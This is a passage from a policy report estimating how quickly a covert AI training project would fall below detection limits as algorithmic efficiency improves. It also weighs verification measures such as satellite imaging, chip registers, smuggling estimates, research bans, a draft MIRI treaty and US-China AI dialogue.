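The calculation requires an estimate of the compute needed to train a decisive model, and no one has trained one. Proposals for international agreements give some idea of how widely views differ. Koopmanschap and Barten collected four proposals that would ban training runs above a set size. One sets the limit at 1e24 FLOP, one at 1e25 and two at 1e27. These limits are policy choices and may include a safety margin, but they differ by a factor of 1,000.

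Over 100 days, a run of 1e24 FLOP takes about 290 H100-equivalents and a run of 1e25 about 2,900, so both are already below the detection limit. A run of 1e27 takes about 290,000, and would fall to the limit after 3.1 years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, or 1.5 years if it improved 9× a year. A site that observers might miss can already produce any capability that takes less than about 3.5e25 FLOP.

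A pioneer also needs compute for experiments. At the three developers that Ostrovsky compares, final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development compute. If a project had to do all its experiments during the same 100 days, it would need at least four times as many chips. That would delay the date when it becomes too small to find by 1.3 years if the compute required falls threefold a year, or by about seven months if it falls ninefold. A project with more time could run its experiments first on the same chips, and a follower could skip many of them. The need for extra compute therefore protects rivals mainly against a hidden project that is rushing to be first.

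The crossing times don't apply if "decisive" means being ahead of a rival, unless sabotage or an agreement stops the rival from growing.

### The rates may not apply to new capabilities

The faster rates in the table apply only to followers. At the 3–6× a year estimated for frontier progress, a requirement of 5e26 FLOP would fall to the detection limit in 1.5 to 2.4 years, and one of 1e28 FLOP in 3.2 to 5.2 years.

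A project cut off from the field could take much longer to become that small. If its efficiency improved 1.3× a year, the rate used earlier for a project that gets no new outside work, its compute requirement would take about ten years to fall from 145,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000. If an agreement froze the frontier and methods then improved twofold a year, the same fall would take 3.9 years, or less for a follower that could distil from an existing model.

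A state is unlikely to be as isolated as the ten-year case assumes, partly because its intelligence service can try to steal what others don't publish. The ten-year figure is more useful as a measure of how much depends on developers keeping their methods and models to themselves.

### Detection could improve

Better detection would push the dates back. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including a group meant for finding covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, so the list shows what governments could try but offers little evidence about how small a project they could find.

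Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely less on satellites than Koopmanschap and Barten do. They treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States have long experience with these three methods and could start using them fairly quickly, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear. A whistleblower programme also depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A project with a tenth of the chips would probably need fewer people, so this evidence would get weaker too, though perhaps more slowly than the evidence from satellite images.

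Spending on chips can also reveal a project. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that financial and procurement intelligence is a good way to uncover undeclared compute, just as banks and police find money launderers who split up their payments. At the H100's 2022 release price of $34,000, a project at the detection limit would still have to buy $340 million worth of chips. That much spending would be hard to hide, so financial investigators might find a project of this size even if satellites missed it. However, the cost falls even faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so if required compute fell ninefold a year, the cost of a fixed capability would fall about 13-fold a year.

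Commercial satellites are improving too. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says that the company's heat-sensing satellites can resolve details as small as 3.5 metres and show when a datacentre starts operating. This is a vendor's claim about large, known sites, and the vendor's customers are investors checking construction schedules. The claim doesn't establish whether the same images would reveal a small site that nobody had reported.

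Better detection would only delay the point at which a decisive project becomes too small to find. The ability to reliably find sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the present limit, would give governments another 2.1 years if the compute required for the project fell threefold each year, one year if it fell ninefold, and about nine months if it fell twentyfold. To remain able to find a project of fixed capability indefinitely, they would have to lower the detection limit as fast as the compute requirement fell.

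### Which assumption matters most?

The central case in the next table is a run of 5e26 FLOP over 100 days, with the compute required falling ninefold each year, a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents and no gain in chip efficiency. Under these assumptions, the requirement falls to the limit after 1.2 years. Each row changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Change that brings the date forward | Change that delays it |
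|---|---|---|
| Starting requirement | 1e25 FLOP: already below the limit | 1e28 FLOP: 2.6 years |
| Detection limit | 100,000, with concealment: 0.2 years | 1,000, with better detection: 2.3 years |
| Yearly fall | 20×: 0.9 years | 3×: 2.4 years |
| Length of the run | 200 days: 0.9 years | 50 days: 1.5 years |
| Chip efficiency | 40% a year: 1.1 years | No gain: 1.2 years |

The starting requirement affects the date most, and it has the least evidence behind it of any assumption. It could also exceed the upper figure of 1e28 FLOP. If a decisive model took 1e29 FLOP, the date would move to 3.6 years. The detection limit affects the date almost as much, largely because nobody knows how much difference concealment makes.

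For a follower with normal access to the field, the disputed rate of algorithmic progress matters somewhat less than either of the other uncertainties. It becomes the most important assumption only if the project might be cut off from the field, in which case the wait could stretch to ten years. The rate also determines how much the other uncertainties matter. If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, a tenfold error in the starting requirement or the detection limit moves the date by about two years, which is long enough to change a government's plans. If the requirement falls twentyfold each year, the same error moves the date by only nine months.

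## Can an agreement keep pace with a falling requirement?

Arms control limits usually restrict the same capability for as long as they are in force. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a 150-kiloton explosion was just as powerful ten years later. An AI agreement could ban or monitor training runs above a set number of FLOP, but as training methods improve, runs below that threshold can produce more capable models every year. Negotiators could lower the threshold regularly, track chips wherever they are, or restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

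### Lowering the limit every year

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 1e23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because 50 to 100 models had passed 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025 and anyone can download some of them.

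Scher and several of his co-authors work at MIRI, which explained the numbers in a separate post. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a developer can measure those only after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. Nobody knows how much compute such a model needs, so as a precaution MIRI chose a limit far below the largest runs. The reason for the lower number, 1e22 FLOP, is more practical. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform that much computation, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident. The same chips would take about two years to perform 1e24 FLOP. These times assume low-precision arithmetic, at about 2.5 times the speed per chip of the earlier examples.

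MIRI also wanted the limit to leave room for better training methods, since it expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute to train as the limit allows. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, that margin would be gone in a year. If it fell tenfold, the margin would be gone in under six months. Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit, and MIRI did not consider the frontier models of late 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense. Measured against Grok 4, the margin would last 5.7 years at the threefold rate or 2.7 years at the tenfold rate.

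Once the margin was gone, members would have to lower the limit to keep the same capabilities out of reach. The table shows how far a limit of 1e24 FLOP would have to fall over three years to do this, and how long a violator would need to reach the new limit.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Limit after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1e24 FLOP | 2 years | 32 years |
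| 2× | 1.25e23 FLOP | 3 months | 4 years |
| 3× | 3.7e22 FLOP | 27 days | 14 months |
| 10× | 1e21 FLOP | 18 hours | 12 days |
| 20× | 1.25e20 FLOP | 2 hours | 35 hours |

The 2× row is closest to the earlier estimate for a world in which an agreement has frozen the frontier but people still improve and publish methods. Even at that rate, two ordinary servers could reach the limit in three months, and at 20× a year they could reach it in an afternoon.

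A commenter on MIRI's post objected that a limit near 1e20 FLOP would be very impractical to enforce, so any plan should avoid having to enforce one. This is a strong objection, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues think that 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, that 1,000 might not be, and that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

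Even if inspectors could enforce a limit, somebody would have to lower it in time. Under the draft, the head of a technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore restore the old, weaker limit by withholding approval. With automatic yearly reductions, the limit would instead keep falling unless both sides agreed to stop it.

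However, negotiators would have to guess the rate in advance. If they planned for 3× a year and the real rate was 10×, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. If they planned for 10× and the real rate was 2×, it would be 125 times too low and would ban a lot of harmless work. The starting point is already controversial. Another commenter pointed out that the EU's AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risk and that California's SB 53 uses 1e26 to define frontier models, so regulators may find even 1e24 extreme.

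### Tracking chips instead of sites

The draft treaty would track chips, so governments would not have to rely on spotting large buildings. Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, into declared facilities. It would register the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the datacentre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

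A register counts the same number of chips whether they are in one building or fifty, so it depends much less on site size than a satellite search does. But, like the search for hidden stocks, it can tolerate fewer missing chips as the requirement falls. The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total, so Scher and colleagues would track down existing chips even if new ones will soon outnumber them.

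Many chips are already outside official control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The first of its two methods starts from court cases and news investigations about chips that left legal supply chains. These allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose datacentres reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. After adjusting for undetected smuggling, false allegations and chips that never reached China, Epoch AI arrived at about 530,000 by this method.

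The second estimate was about 700,000, the number of sellers in China's grey market multiplied by the volume each was likely to handle. The two results are similar, which is somewhat reassuring, but both have wide ranges. The first depends heavily on the assumption that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Also, most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

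Even if inspectors found 99% of these 660,000 chips, the remaining 6,600 could complete a run of about 2.3e25 FLOP in 100 days, 23 times the draft treaty's limit.

Governments can use trade records to detect missing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips. Such a comparison helps a government judge how incomplete its register is, but it does not show where the chips went.

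The register would also have to keep up with production. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is three times the estimated total smuggled into China through the end of 2025. If 1% of that quarter's shipments went missing, the loss would be 20,000 H100-equivalents, twice the detection limit.

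Barnett recommends that governments require new chips to work only if they securely report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. The location mechanisms are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that a competent state could not secretly defeat. Existing chips would need modification, which is possible only if inspectors know where the chips are.

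Missing chips would wear out, since AI chips typically last only a few years. But if half of them failed every two years, the hidden stock would shrink by a factor of only 1.4 a year. The compute required for a given capability would probably fall faster, so the surviving chips could still become more dangerous.

### Restricting research on efficiency

Restricting research would slow the fall in the compute that AI requires. The draft treaty would ban or monitor work that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or more capable. It would also cover distributed training and the design of better AI chips, because more efficient chips would make a datacentre easier to conceal. Developers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

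Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, partly because a sudden advance could outpace any schedule of limits. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut required compute by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate.

A ban could greatly slow the fall in required compute. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher guesses that legal penalties and social disapproval would reduce research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this estimate speculative. The earlier calibration by Cunningham and colleagues roughly implies that if research continued at a tenth of its present level, the compute required would fall only about 1.3-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold if effort and efficiency both kept tripling every year. If efficiency has been improving tenfold a year, the fall would be about 1.8-fold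 instead of 1,000-fold. These figures assume that the remaining researchers are no better than average and that AI systems do not replace the people who stop.

Scher leaves open which research a treaty should ban and focuses on how governments could check compliance. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best sources on secret projects. A treaty could pay informants, as the American securities regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews might also work because few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.

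At known companies, AI systems could review code and alert human inspectors only when they found something suspicious. Inspectors could also check training runs at registered datacentres for methods that are not on an approved list. A secret team could still invent a better method, but it would run a high risk of being caught if it used that method on the largest clusters.

The main difficulty is that useful research can require very little compute. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. He adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need more compute and are easier to notice. A ban would therefore be better at stopping methods that help only in huge runs than small-scale improvements that a hidden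 project could use.

The scope of a ban is another problem. If it covered only training methods, developers could keep improving their data. In experiments by Patel and Han, better data accounted for more of the recent savings than new training recipes did. But inspectors would struggle to decide which data improvements to prohibit. A broader ban would prohibit more ordinary science, and enforcing it would involve interviews, workplace surveillance and possibly lie detectors. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression.

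Automated research would make a ban much harder to enforce, because an AI researcher is easy to copy and does not appear on a payroll. Inspectors would have to monitor inference on nearly every relevant cluster, including those too small to find. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems at least raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring human researchers. He is unsure whether countries could verify a ban at all.

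The sacrifices would also be large. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. They accept this because they believe superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction. A government mainly worried about its rivals would probably demand a solution that required smaller sacrifices.

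### Why Barnett advises acting early

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, who also works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI and judges whether each could be reversed. He thinks governments could overcome a refusal to accept inspections, and could recover from losing track of existing chips, though with difficulty. He rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. These ratings are informal judgements, but this one is hard to dispute because nobody can make everyone forget a published method. Governments might still be able to slow further progress.

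Each year of delay has the same effect as starting with a weaker limit. If the 1e24 FLOP limit came into force two years from now, it would permit a model that takes 9e24 FLOP to train today if the compute required fell threefold a year, or 1e26 FLOP if it fell tenfold. Barnett adds that there is no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained, so governments that wait for certainty may act too late.

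For this reason he recommends preparing now, without yet halting AI development. Governments would locate AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop monitoring equipment and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. The United States and China could also tell each other where their main AI datacentres are.

The case for acting early is strongest for chip tracking. Recording a chip when it is sold is far easier than finding it years later, and the records would be useful even if governments never limited training. The case for an early ban on research is weaker, because a ban would have serious drawbacks from the first day and might turn out to be unnecessary.

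### What the United States and China have agreed to discuss

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The White House announcement did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

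US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, before a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for Shenzhen later that month. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The reported topics did not include training limits, chip registers or the exposure of AI sites. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

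Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to work on notifying each other of incidents, but did not expect comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. An incident channel could still help under an exposure agreement, because a government alarmed by a rival's new site could ask about it before considering an attack. But it would have to decide whether to believe the answer, and the announced arrangements do not provide for inspections.

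### What an exposure agreement could borrow

An exposure agreement lets the race continue, so adding a broad ban on efficiency research would make it a very different kind of agreement. It would therefore have to cope with the full rate of efficiency progress. It could still use chip declarations, regular reviews and an expiry date. No such agreement exists, so the likely effects of these measures can only be inferred.

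With chip declarations, a rival could compare the number of chips a country had made or bought with the number at its exposed sites, and ask where the rest were. An agreement should cap this remainder at a fixed number, not a percentage. A country with 2 million H100-equivalents that left 95% of them exposed could keep 100,000 elsewhere, ten times the hidden reserve considered earlier. The cap would also have to fall as methods improved.

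Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips at declared sites makes them easier to disable and so strengthens deterrence, which is close to the reasoning behind MAIM. But the declaration is also a list of targets, so a state that expects sabotage has a reason to leave some chips off it. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared strategic arms under the START I treaty of 1991. They could accept that risk partly because they also had hidden submarines, but an exposure agreement is meant to rule out any hidden reserve.

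Regular reviews would let the parties lower the size threshold above which sites must remain exposed. To keep the threshold within a factor of two of the right value, they would have to meet about every seven months if the compute required fell threefold a year, or every three to four months if it fell tenfold. They would also need evidence about efficiency, such as the company reports that Chan and colleagues propose. Inspectors could check how much compute the newest open-weight models had needed to match earlier leaders. Without better detection, however, a lower threshold would not help rivals find the smaller sites.

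An expiry date would force both governments to decide whether the visible sites were still the ones that mattered. In the earlier central case, a project that starts at 5e26 FLOP falls below the detection limit after 1.2 years, and one that starts at 1e28 does so after 2.6 years. A five-year agreement would outlast both, so a term of one or two years would be safer. But with a short term, each side might secretly prepare protected sites to use once the agreement ended. Automatic renewal would weaken that incentive, but it could keep an outdated agreement in force because neither side wanted to reopen negotiations.
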